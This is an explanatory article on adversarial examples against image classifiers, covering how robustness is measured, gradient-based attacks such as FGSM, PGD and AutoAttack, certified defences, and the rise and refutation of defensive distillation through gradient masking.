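# Certified defences, distillation and adversarial training for robust image classifiers

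## Adversarial images and how robustness to them is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. For example, it might label a scanned digit as one of 0 to 9, or a photograph as "frog" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. An attacker can change the pixel values of a correctly classified picture by amounts too small for a person to notice and make the network give a wrong answer, often with high confidence. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. A classifier is robust to the extent that no such pictures exist for it.

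Much of the work on defences against adversarial images falls into three families. Adversarial training attacks the network as it learns and trains it on the resulting images with their correct labels. Distillation trains a network on the output probabilities of another network instead of on plain labels. Certified defences provide a mathematical proof, for individual images, that no change below a stated size can alter the network's classification.

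### What counts as an adversarial example

The name "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). They used a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS to search for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that would make a network assign a picture to a wrong class of their choosing. They altered a set of quite different pictures so that AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier of the time, labelled every one "ostrich". The same altered picture often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different structure or different training data, an effect researchers call transfer.

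*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial image as an altered picture that a human annotator labels the same as the original but a program labels differently. Researchers cannot put a human annotator inside an optimisation loop, so in practice they measure the distance between the two pictures instead. They assume that the true label still holds if the change is smaller than some limit, and the field's robustness figures depend on that assumption.

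To the program, a picture is a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, 3,072 values in all, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The network turns the list into one score per class. These scores are the logits, written z, and the class with the highest logit is the network's answer. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

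Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss then compares these probabilities with the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, L = −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. In this example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights, using the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. An attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. This is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel value, showing whether to raise or lower that value to increase the loss.

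### Why small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial images because they behave too much like linear functions. When a linear function has enough inputs, small changes to each can add up to a large change in the output. Earlier guesses had attributed the vulnerability to the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

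Take a score that is just a weighted sum of the 3,072 values, where every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker raises each value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every change now pushes the score in the same direction, and the total shift is

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If each of a linear classifier's n inputs can change by at most ε and its weights have average size m, the score can shift by up to ε·m·n. This worst case grows with n even though the limit on each change stays the same. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and a largest change of 8/255, the shift is about 0.96. In a two-class classifier that converts the score to a probability with the logistic function, that is enough to lower the probability of the right class from 62% to 39%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and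 typically shift the score by only √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017, some fifty-five times less. A network can therefore classify grainy photographs correctly and still fail on adversarial images.

For a linear classifier, the fast gradient sign method finds the most damaging change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and changing each pixel by 0.25 in the most damaging direction raised it to 99%. They also found that training a neural network with random noise gave it little protection against attack. A network trained with random changes of ±0.25 at every pixel misclassified 86.2% of the attacked digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without them.

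### Norms and budgets

Most papers measure the size of a change δ to an image with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm the attacker's change may have.

The choice of norm matters because it determines how an attacker can distribute changes across an image. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every value by up to the limit, while an ℓ2 budget restricts the combined size of the changes, so larger changes to some values leave less room to change others. In an image with 3,072 values, changing each by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for images of that size. Spread evenly, a budget of 0.5 allows a change of only about 2.3/255 per value. In *Towards Evaluating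 the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) conceded that no such distance matches human perception perfectly and did not judge which is best.

The number 255 comes from image files, which commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 is eight of those steps, about 3% of the range. Much smaller changes can fool an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner got Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, to misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. A budget above 0.5, or half the range, is meaningless. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that it lets an attacker turn any picture uniformly grey, which leaves no correct answer.

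Four public datasets recur:

| Dataset | Pictures | Classes | Values per picture | Usual budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 784 | ℓ∞ 0.1 and 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs, 32 × 32 | 10 | 3,072 | ℓ∞ 2/255 and 8/255; ℓ2 0.5 |
| TinyImageNet | colour photographs, 64 × 64 | 200 | 12,288 | ℓ∞ 1/255 |
| ImageNet | colour photographs, often cropped to 224 × 224 | 1,000 | about 150,000 | ℓ∞ 4/255; ℓ2 3.0 |

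MNIST allows a budget as large as 0.3 because its pixels are close to pure black or pure white, and people can still read the altered digits easily. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted the budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 4/255 for its public benchmark of robust classifiers. The smaller budgets, 2/255 and 1/255, appear mostly in work on proofs of robustness.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

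The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, carries the weighted-sum trick over to a real network. The sign of the gradient takes the place of the sign of the weights:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

FGSM needs only one gradient computation, which is enough to fool an undefended network. An MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained with standard training classified 99.2% of clean test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after FGSM with a budget of 0.3.

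One big step is a good plan only if the loss really is close to linear across the whole budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption and takes many small steps, with a fresh gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which brings the picture back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. For an ℓ∞ budget the projection simply clips each value to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. The attack often starts from a random point inside the budget, and the attacker can run it again from others. (Despite the name, it climbs: the attacker wants the loss to go up.)

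Attacks with more steps were more effective against a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under single-step FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

To test whether a better attack could have reduced accuracy much further, they took a handful of images and restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each one. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up rather well for their own networks, but not for other people's.

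### AutoAttack

By 2020, defences routinely had high reported accuracy under PGD but failed when other researchers attacked them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this partly to PGD itself. Its result depends heavily on a step size that the evaluator, usually the defence's inventor, has to choose. PGD can also stall when it uses the cross-entropy loss, because the gradient is zero when the network's probability for the correct class rounds to exactly 1. A designer can cause this, even by accident, by multiplying all the logits by a large constant, which doesn't change the network's predicted classes.

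Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. The first is Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. The second attack is a version of Auto-PGD that targets, in turn, each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. Its loss, the difference of logits ratio, divides the gap between the correct logit and the target logit by a gap among the largest logits. Multiplying every logit by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so a large constant no longer hides a model's weakness from the attack.

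The other two parts add variety. The targeted Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) searches for the smallest change that moves an image into another class, whereas PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed budget. Square Attack tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that help, as measured by the network's output scores alone. Because it uses no gradients, it is useful against gradient masking, where a network's gradients no longer guide an attacker although adversarial examples still exist.

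A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, the attacks individually left accuracies of 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10%. Together they left 44.04%, less than any single one, because they succeed on partly different pictures. The published figure for that network, measured with PGD, was close at 47.04%. The attacks differed far more on another CIFAR-10 defence, which kept 89.48% accuracy under the first and 0.00% under the second. Across 49 networks from published papers, Croce and Hein got a lower accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, by more than ten points in 13 cases and by more than thirty in eight.

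### What the attacker knows

FGSM, PGD and the first three parts of AutoAttack are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's structure and weights and can compute any gradient. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the output, and may not be able to do even that.

Carlini and Wagner defended the assumption of a white-box attacker as conservative and realistic, since someone with only query access can train a substitute network, attack that, and rely on the attack transferring to the original. Transferred attacks are weaker than white-box ones, so testing a defence only against them overstates its robustness. The CIFAR-10 network that scored 50.0% under seven-step white-box PGD scored 64.2% when the attacker computed the images on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when the copy had been trained only on unaltered images.

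The designer of an adaptive attack goes beyond white-box access by studying the particular defence, working out why standard attacks fail on it, and building an attack around that reason. This takes time and ingenuity, and nobody can standardise it. To deal with this difficulty, Croce and colleagues exclude some classifiers from their benchmark, RobustBench. These are classifiers whose gradients are zero, that give random answers, or that solve an optimisation problem for every picture, because those features tend to hinder standard attacks without adding much robustness. For the networks they admit, they treat AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary, and are interested in the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure that any attack has produced. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test that every new defence should face.

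### The worst case, from below and from above

What all these attacks try to reach is the worst-case loss, the highest loss available anywhere within the budget:

worst-case loss = max L(x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Computing the worst case exactly is NP-hard, even for networks with a single layer, so exact methods do not scale to large networks. What researchers can do is trap it between two numbers. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, set out the relation on which modern robust training rests:

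loss found by an attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from a relaxation

The left half holds because an attack tries particular changes, and the loss at any one of them cannot exceed the maximum over all of them. The right half holds because a relaxation replaces the set of outputs that the network can produce within the budget with a larger, simpler set that contains it, and the maximum loss over the larger set cannot be lower. The crudest relaxation, interval bound propagation (IBP), passes a lower and an upper limit for every value through the network layer by layer. The resulting box contains every real output along with many impossible ones.

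The same reasoning applies when one counts pictures, and it fixes the order of the three accuracies that papers report. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Certified accuracy is the share for which it is correct and a verifier, a program that searches for proofs, has shown that no change within the budget alters the answer. Call a picture safe if it is correctly classified and truly has no adversarial example within the budget. Every safe picture survives every attack, so the survivors include all the safe pictures, plus any whose adversarial examples the attack missed. Adding a further attack can strike pictures off the list of survivors and can never put one back. For a given network, then, the best known robust accuracy can only fall as attacks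 improve. A sound proof exists only for safe pictures, so certified accuracy sits at or below the true figure, and a better verifier can only raise it:

certified accuracy ≤ true robustness ≤ robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

The upper limit on robustness found by attacks and the lower limit proved by certification are sometimes close. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a network that Melis and colleagues trained to be certifiable has a clean accuracy of 53.69%, a robust accuracy of 36.69% under AutoAttack and a certified accuracy of 35.84%. Its true robust accuracy is therefore between 35.84% and 36.69%, and no future attack within that budget can push it below the certified figure. The range is similarly narrow for an MNIST network tested by Croce and Hein, which has a verified accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under attack.

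For an adversarially trained network, the limits can be very far apart. For example, the teacher of the CIFAR-10 network above reaches 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% under AutoAttack, both higher than its student's. Its certified accuracy is about zero, as the verifier could not certify any of the first ten pictures, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each. This does not show that those pictures have adversarial examples, so the teacher's true robustness could be anywhere between roughly 0 and 41.99%. Most specialists would expect it to be near the upper end, because such networks have withstood many attacks, but this has not been proved.

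### The trouble with a single budget

All three accuracies also depend on the perturbation budget, and the conventions for setting it are open to challenge. Croce and colleagues accept that resistance to small ℓp changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises a different objection, that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images so heavily that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. However, AutoAttack is not designed to evade detectors, so the finding is better evidence about AutoAttack than about what a determined attacker could do.

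A newer criticism, which seems harder to answer, is that benchmarks measure robust accuracy at only one perturbation budget, although accuracy falls as the budget grows. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) traced the whole curve of accuracy against budget for 30 defended networks, using attacks that search for the smallest successful change to each image. The curves fall at different rates and sometimes cross, so a network that ranks above another at the standard budget can rank below it at a larger one. When they moved the budget from its standard value, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks shifted by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet networks shifted by at least two in the ℓ∞ ranking.

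## Defensive distillation and how it was broken

Before AutoAttack, the inventors of a defence usually tested it against published attacks, and a defence could do very well on these tests without being very robust. Defensive distillation is the standard example. In November 2015, its inventors reported that it cut the success rate of one attack on MNIST digits from 95.89% to 0.45%. Eight months later, two other researchers made three small changes to that attack and succeeded on 96.4% of the digits.

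### Soft labels and temperature

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean developed distillation to make networks smaller. A large network, or a group of networks working together, is often more accurate than a small one but needs too much computing power for a phone. In distillation, the large network, the teacher, labels the training images with its output probabilities, and a smaller network, the student, trains on those labels.

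An ordinary "hard" label names one class, while a soft label gives a probability for every class and so holds more information. If someone writes a 7 that resembles a 1, the hard label is still "7", but the teacher might assign 0.6 to 7 and 0.4 to 1. The student can learn from these probabilities that the two digits look alike.

On most training images, though, a well-trained network puts nearly all its probability on one class, so its soft labels are hardly softer than hard ones. Distillation gets round this by dividing the logits by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

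pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the usual softmax, and logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 10 the same logits give 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, and at T = 100 the three probabilities are almost equal. A temperature below 1 pushes the top class's probability towards 1. Temperature never changes the order of the classes, so it does not affect which class the network picks. The teacher and student train at the same high temperature, and the student then classifies new images at T = 1.

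### Training a network on its own probabilities

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept the procedure and changed its purpose. Their student is the same size as its teacher, because they wanted a more robust network and had no interest in a smaller one. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network on the hard labels, with the softmax at a high temperature T.
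2. Run it on every training image, still at T, and record its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, again at T.
4. Discard the first network and classify new images with the second one at T = 1.

Training on hard labels pushes the probability of every wrong class towards zero, even for an image that has features of two classes, such as an 8 that contains most of a 3. Papernot and colleagues argued for defensive distillation on the grounds that this makes networks overconfident and fits them too tightly to the training images. They expected the second network, trained on soft labels, to have an output that changes more smoothly around those images, which would leave an attacker less to exploit.

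They noted an awkward point in this reasoning themselves. The loss on soft labels is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so a perfectly trained student would copy its teacher and have the same adversarial examples. They attributed the difference they saw in practice to real training only approximating the best solution.

The linear explanation of adversarial examples from Goodfellow and colleagues is another reason to doubt defensive distillation. If the vulnerability comes from many small changes adding up across thousands of input dimensions, and has little to do with overfitting, it isn't clear why smoother labels should remove it.

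### The sensitivity argument

Papernot and colleagues also offered a mathematical argument. It concerns the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output probability changes with each input value. Differentiating the softmax with temperature gives

∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · pᵢ · Σₗ pₗ (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" concluded that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature T shrinks every entry of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, partly because of the factor 1/T. When these entries are small, the network responds weakly to small changes in the image, and gradients give an attacker little guidance.

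The conclusion fails for a confident network. If the logits of two classes differ by 10, the product of their probabilities is about 0.000045 at T = 1 and 0.197 at T = 10. Dividing the second product by 10 gives 0.0197, so the network is still over 400 times more sensitive at the higher temperature.

A network trained at temperature T can lower its loss by making all its logits T times larger. This exactly cancels the division by T, so the probabilities and the Jacobian are the same as they would have been without a temperature.

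The deployed network runs at T = 1, where the formula does not guarantee lower sensitivity. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that they had only an intuition that training at a high temperature stores the lower sensitivity in the weights, where it survives the return to T = 1. They left the formal analysis to future work.

### The first results

In experiments, defensive distillation appeared to work very well. Papernot and colleagues tested it with a saliency attack that some of them had published earlier. The attack ranks the input values by how much changing each one would raise the score of a chosen wrong class and lower the other scores, then sets the highest-ranked ones to an extreme value. It repeats this until it succeeds or has changed 112 values. They ran it on 100 test images from each dataset, targeting each of the nine wrong classes, for 900 attempts per network.

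| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 40 | 0.45% | 9.34% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Defensive distillation had little effect on clean accuracy. At T = 20, accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10. The defence required two rounds of training, but it did not slow classification or require the defender to generate adversarial examples.

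In the row for T = 1, a student trained on its teacher's probabilities at the ordinary temperature was about as easy to attack as an undefended network, so the protection came from raising the temperature. Papernot and colleagues also tried replacing the teacher's probabilities with uniformly smoothed labels, 0.9 for the correct class and a small constant for each of the others, and the attack still succeeded 86% of the time on MNIST. They took this as evidence that the defence depended on the information in the teacher's probabilities about which classes resemble each other. The result fits equally well with the idea that the labels hardly mattered and the temperature provided all the protection.

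They also measured robustness as the average share of input values an attacker has to change. On MNIST it rose from 1.55% to 14.08%. But 14.08% of an MNIST image's 784 values is about 110, and the attack was limited to changing 112, so the higher figure mostly reflects that limit.

Distillation at T = 100 increased the number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average gradient size below 10⁻⁴⁰ from 8 to 7,908, out of 10,000. Papernot and colleagues described the gradients as reduced by factors of more than 10³⁰ and interpreted this as smoothness. However, they ran their calculations in 32-bit arithmetic, where the smallest positive number that keeps full precision is about 10⁻³⁸ and the smallest of any kind is about 10⁻⁴⁵. Most of the distilled model's gradients were therefore at the bottom of the range the computer could represent.

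They also argued that the defence would not start an arms race. They wrote that existing attacks were approximately optimal for any network, so even an attacker who knew about the distillation would have no clear way to adapt.

### Why the gradients vanished

Carlini and Wagner (2016) reported in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the absolute values of an undistilled MNIST network's ten logits added up to 5.8 on average. On a network distilled at T = 100, they added up to 482, about 83 times as much. Training to minimise the loss had scaled up the logits to cancel the temperature.

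Dividing the logits by the temperature cancels the scaling at T = 100, but not at T = 1. Suppose an ordinary network has two classes and their logits differ by 2, which gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. After distillation at T = 100, the gap is about 200, and at T = 1 the second class has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. A 32-bit floating-point number can't hold a value that small, so the computer stores zero. This happens once the gap reaches about 104. The corresponding gap in the ordinary network is 1.04, which makes the winning class just under three times as probable as the other.

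In the formula for the Jacobian, the term with l = i is zero because it subtracts a quantity from itself. Every other term contains the product of two different classes' probabilities. If one class has probability 1 and the rest have probability 0, every such product is zero, and so is the whole Jacobian.

Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't move the boundaries between the classes. The highest logit stays highest for every image, so an image that fooled the network before still fools it afterwards. The attacker loses only the gradient. A large constant on the logits, whether deliberate or accidental, also makes PGD stall on the cross-entropy loss. Inflated logits would also explain the higher confidence that Papernot and colleagues measured in distilled networks and counted as a benefit.

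### Repairing the saliency attack

Distillation stopped both versions of the saliency attack, but for different reasons. Papernot and colleagues tested their defence against a version that used gradients of the probabilities, which failed because those gradients were zero. The original version used gradients of the logits, which were not zero, but it also failed.

Carlini and Wagner traced this second failure to a weakness that the attack had always had. It gives equal weight to every change in a logit, whether or not the change affects the outcome. A rise in the lowest logit from −100 to −90 counts as much as a fall in the highest from 10 to 0, although the first has almost no effect on the classification and the second may change it. The attack could therefore reject a pixel that helped the target class a great deal merely because it also raised the score of a class that had almost no chance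 of being chosen. The attack usually succeeded on ordinary networks anyway, but this weakness made it fail when the logits were a hundred times larger.

They repaired the attack with three small changes. They divided the logits by T before the softmax, which restored the probabilities to a normal range, and took gradients of those probabilities. They replaced a product in the ranking rule with a difference. They also changed one pixel at a time, whereas the original attack searched over pairs. Because probabilities always sum to 1, the new rule amounts to changing the pixel that raises the target class's probability fastest.

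Against a network distilled at T = 100, the repaired attack reached the chosen wrong class on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, just under 5% of the image. Against an undistilled network, it succeeded on 86% of images and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner said they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so these results don't show that distillation made the network weaker. They did refute the claim that an attacker had no way to adapt. The original attack was good enough for undefended networks but had never been close to optimal.

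Their advice to designers was to find out why an attack fails before crediting the defence, because the reason may be superficial.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

A month later came the larger paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, with three new attacks that owed nothing to the saliency method. They became known together as the Carlini–Wagner attack. Each looks for the smallest change δ that moves an image x into a chosen class t, by minimising

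‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

The first term keeps the change small. The second, f, is positive until the classifier puts the image in class t. The constant c sets the balance between them, and the attack searches for the smallest c that succeeds.

The attack's strength depends mostly on the choice of f. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates on undefended networks. Cross-entropy, which earlier attacks had used, performed worst, and the best candidate found changes up to three times smaller. The gradient of cross-entropy averages about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image but about 2⁻¹ close to the adversarial one. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end, and the search overshoots. Undefended networks thus already have a mild form of the small-gradient problem that distillation made severe.

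The function they settled on uses only the logits:

f(x′) = max( max{zᵢ : i ≠ t} − zₜ, −κ )

The inner part of f is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. With κ = 0, f reaches zero as soon as these two logits are equal. A larger κ makes the search continue until the target leads by κ, so the network misclassifies the resulting image with high confidence. Because f does not use the softmax, its gradient is not lost to rounding. If distillation makes the logits 100 times larger, f and its gradient also become 100 times larger, and the search for c compensates.

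The ℓ2 attack writes the altered image as ½(tanh w + 1), which keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, and searches over w, which can take any value. The ℓ0 attack minimises the number of changed pixels. It runs the ℓ2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributed least, freezes that pixel at its original value, and repeats until the attack no longer succeeds. For the ℓ∞ norm, penalising only the largest change works badly, because the search reduces the change to one pixel while the change to another grows. The ℓ∞ attack therefore penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by a tenth whenever all the changes fall below it.

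All three attacks succeeded on every image tested, against both distilled and undistilled networks. The distances below are averages for a randomly chosen target class. The distilled networks were trained at a temperature of T = 100.

| Measure of change | MNIST, undistilled | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undistilled | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed (ℓ0) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
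| Euclidean length (ℓ2) | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change (ℓ∞) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. That is fair for MNIST but a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances grew by about 80%. Still, the attack never failed, and the ℓ∞ distance on CIFAR-10 was only 0.023, or about 6/255, which is within the 8/255 budget that later became standard.

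They also repeated the temperature experiment, using MNIST networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100. The old saliency attack succeeded less often as the temperature rose, as the inventors had reported. But the average ℓ2 distance that the new attack needed was essentially uncorrelated with temperature (a correlation of −0.05).

### Attacks that transfer

An attacker can also avoid using the distilled network's gradients by computing adversarial images on an undefended network and relying on them to transfer to the distilled one. Carlini and Wagner argued that any real defence must prevent this transfer.

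They raised κ to make the transfer more reliable. An image that barely crosses into the wrong class on one network may fall just short on another, whereas one that goes well past the boundary has some margin. In a first experiment, they trained two ordinary MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data. The share of images that transferred rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20. When the receiving network was distilled, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40.

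An attacker with only query access can also break defensive distillation. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) recount in *Stochastic Substitute Training* that Papernot and a different set of co-authors evaded the defence with a substitute network, independently of Carlini and Wagner. Papernot and McDaniel, who both worked on that attack, were also among the inventors of the defence.

Hashemi and colleagues took the idea further with an attacker who sees the defended network's logits but none of its weights. The attacker adds random noise of various strengths to the images they want to alter, records the logits the defended network returns for each noisy copy, and trains a substitute to reproduce those logits. From these copies, the substitute learns how the logits change around each image. This is again distillation, now carried out by the attacker, and it produces a student that copies the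 defended network's behaviour but has the usable gradients that network lacked.

### What inflated logits do not explain

Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported a result that has never fitted neatly with the usual account of defensive distillation. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, they tested the defence against the single-step fast gradient sign method. With a perturbation budget of 0.3 on MNIST, the attack succeeded 88.03% of the time on an undefended network and less than 1.5% of the time on one distilled at T = 100.

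The single-step attack still failed when Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature T, a change that had made the other attacks work again. Zero gradients alone therefore don't seem to explain the failure, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they were "unable to explain this phenomenon".

Distillation probably changes the network in some way beyond multiplying the logits by a constant. If it did only that, dividing the logits by the constant would have restored an ordinary network, and the single-step attack would have worked on it. The distances on CIFAR-10 would also not have grown by 80%, and transfer would not have needed twice the κ. Some of these differences could be ordinary variation between training runs. Whatever the change is, it adds little protection, because an attacker who takes many steps or transfers adversarial examples from another network still succeeds every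 time.

### The inventors' response

The report on the single-step attack appeared in July 2016, the same month as the first break. Though it is sometimes read as a reply to that break, it is a weak one, because Papernot and McDaniel neither mention nor test the repaired saliency attack. They show that distillation stops a second published attack in its original form, which was not in dispute.

Papernot and McDaniel (2017) responded in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, conceding that attackers could evade the original defence both by transfer and by better optimisation. They attributed this to gradient masking, meaning that the defence had destroyed the gradients that attacks relied on without reducing the network's errors.

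The extended version keeps the two rounds of training but little else. The temperature stays at 1 throughout, so it does not push the logits to grow. The first network supplies a measure of its uncertainty instead of probabilities. This measure is how much the logits vary when each training image is run through the network 20 times with some units randomly switched off (dropout). The second network has an extra class for outliers. Each training label splits its probability between the correct class and the outlier class, with more going to the outlier class when the first network was more uncertain about the image. The second network should then classify an adversarial image either correctly or as an outlier. An added term in the loss deals with very small changes to an image.

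On MNIST the extended network had a clean accuracy of 97.28%, against 98.41% for an undefended one, and it sent fewer than 1% of unaltered digits to the outlier class. Three attacks had fooled the undefended network between 90.8% and 96.0% of the time. Against the single-step and saliency attacks, the extended network handled a large fraction of altered digits correctly when the ℓ2 length of the change was below 4. An optimisation attack of the Carlini–Wagner kind could still get past it with κ between 2 and 2.5. Papernot and McDaniel also checked for masking by attacking the network through substitutes. These attacks did about as well as white-box ones, a better result on this check than the original defence could have achieved.

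They called the evaluation preliminary, and it covered only MNIST. They aimed existing attacks at the real classes but did not design one around the outlier class. The first version had failed because of a similar omission. Similar ideas have a discouraging record. Hashemi and colleagues recount that Carlini showed an attacker could get past ten methods of detecting adversarial images by changing the loss function.

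The extension did not restore the method's reputation. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, gives defensive distillation its own heading because it was so well known, but notes that it could be classed as gradient masking. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes the extension as an attempt to get around the masking. By then, researchers were using distilled networks as targets for new attacks. In *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reported a faster white-box attack that fooled these networks 100% of the time, and black-box attacks that had considerable success. Distillation was later used in a different way, to transfer some of the robustness of an already robust teacher network to a student.

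### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Defensive distillation was one case of a common failure. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR machine-learning conference whose inventors claimed robustness to white-box attacks without offering a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, within the attack limits the inventors had set.

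Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design guarantees gradient masking. They describe three ways this happens and how to get around each one.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. A typical cause is a step that cleans up the image before classification and has no derivative. In Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, the attacker runs the real defence forwards but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the cleaned image is close to the original, the approximation can simply return its input unchanged. The resulting gradients are slightly off, but they are good enough over many iterations.

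Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly alter the image or the network on each run. A gradient from one random draw may conflict with the gradient from the next, so the attacker averages over many draws.

Vanishing and exploding gradients often come from defences that run an optimisation loop on every image before classifying it. The unrolled loop is effectively an extremely deep network, so the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows extremely large as it passes through. To avoid this, the attacker writes the image as a function of another variable, choosing the function so that the loop leaves its output unchanged, and then computes the gradient without passing through the loop.

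Four of the seven defences ended with an accuracy of 0%, and two others with 5% and 9%. Three of these six were tested alone, without the adversarial training that their inventors had proposed to combine with them. The seventh kept 55% on MNIST. Athalye and colleagues argue that its underlying principle offers no protection either, and that the ideal attack failed only because of imperfections in practice.

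They also listed five symptoms that should make a designer suspicious:

- Single-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps. The longer attack should be at least as strong, so it has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones, although the white-box attacker knows everything the other does and more.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. With no limit, the attacker could swap in a different picture, so any attack that works at all should reach 100%.
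- Random sampling inside the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A much larger budget doesn't bring a higher success rate.

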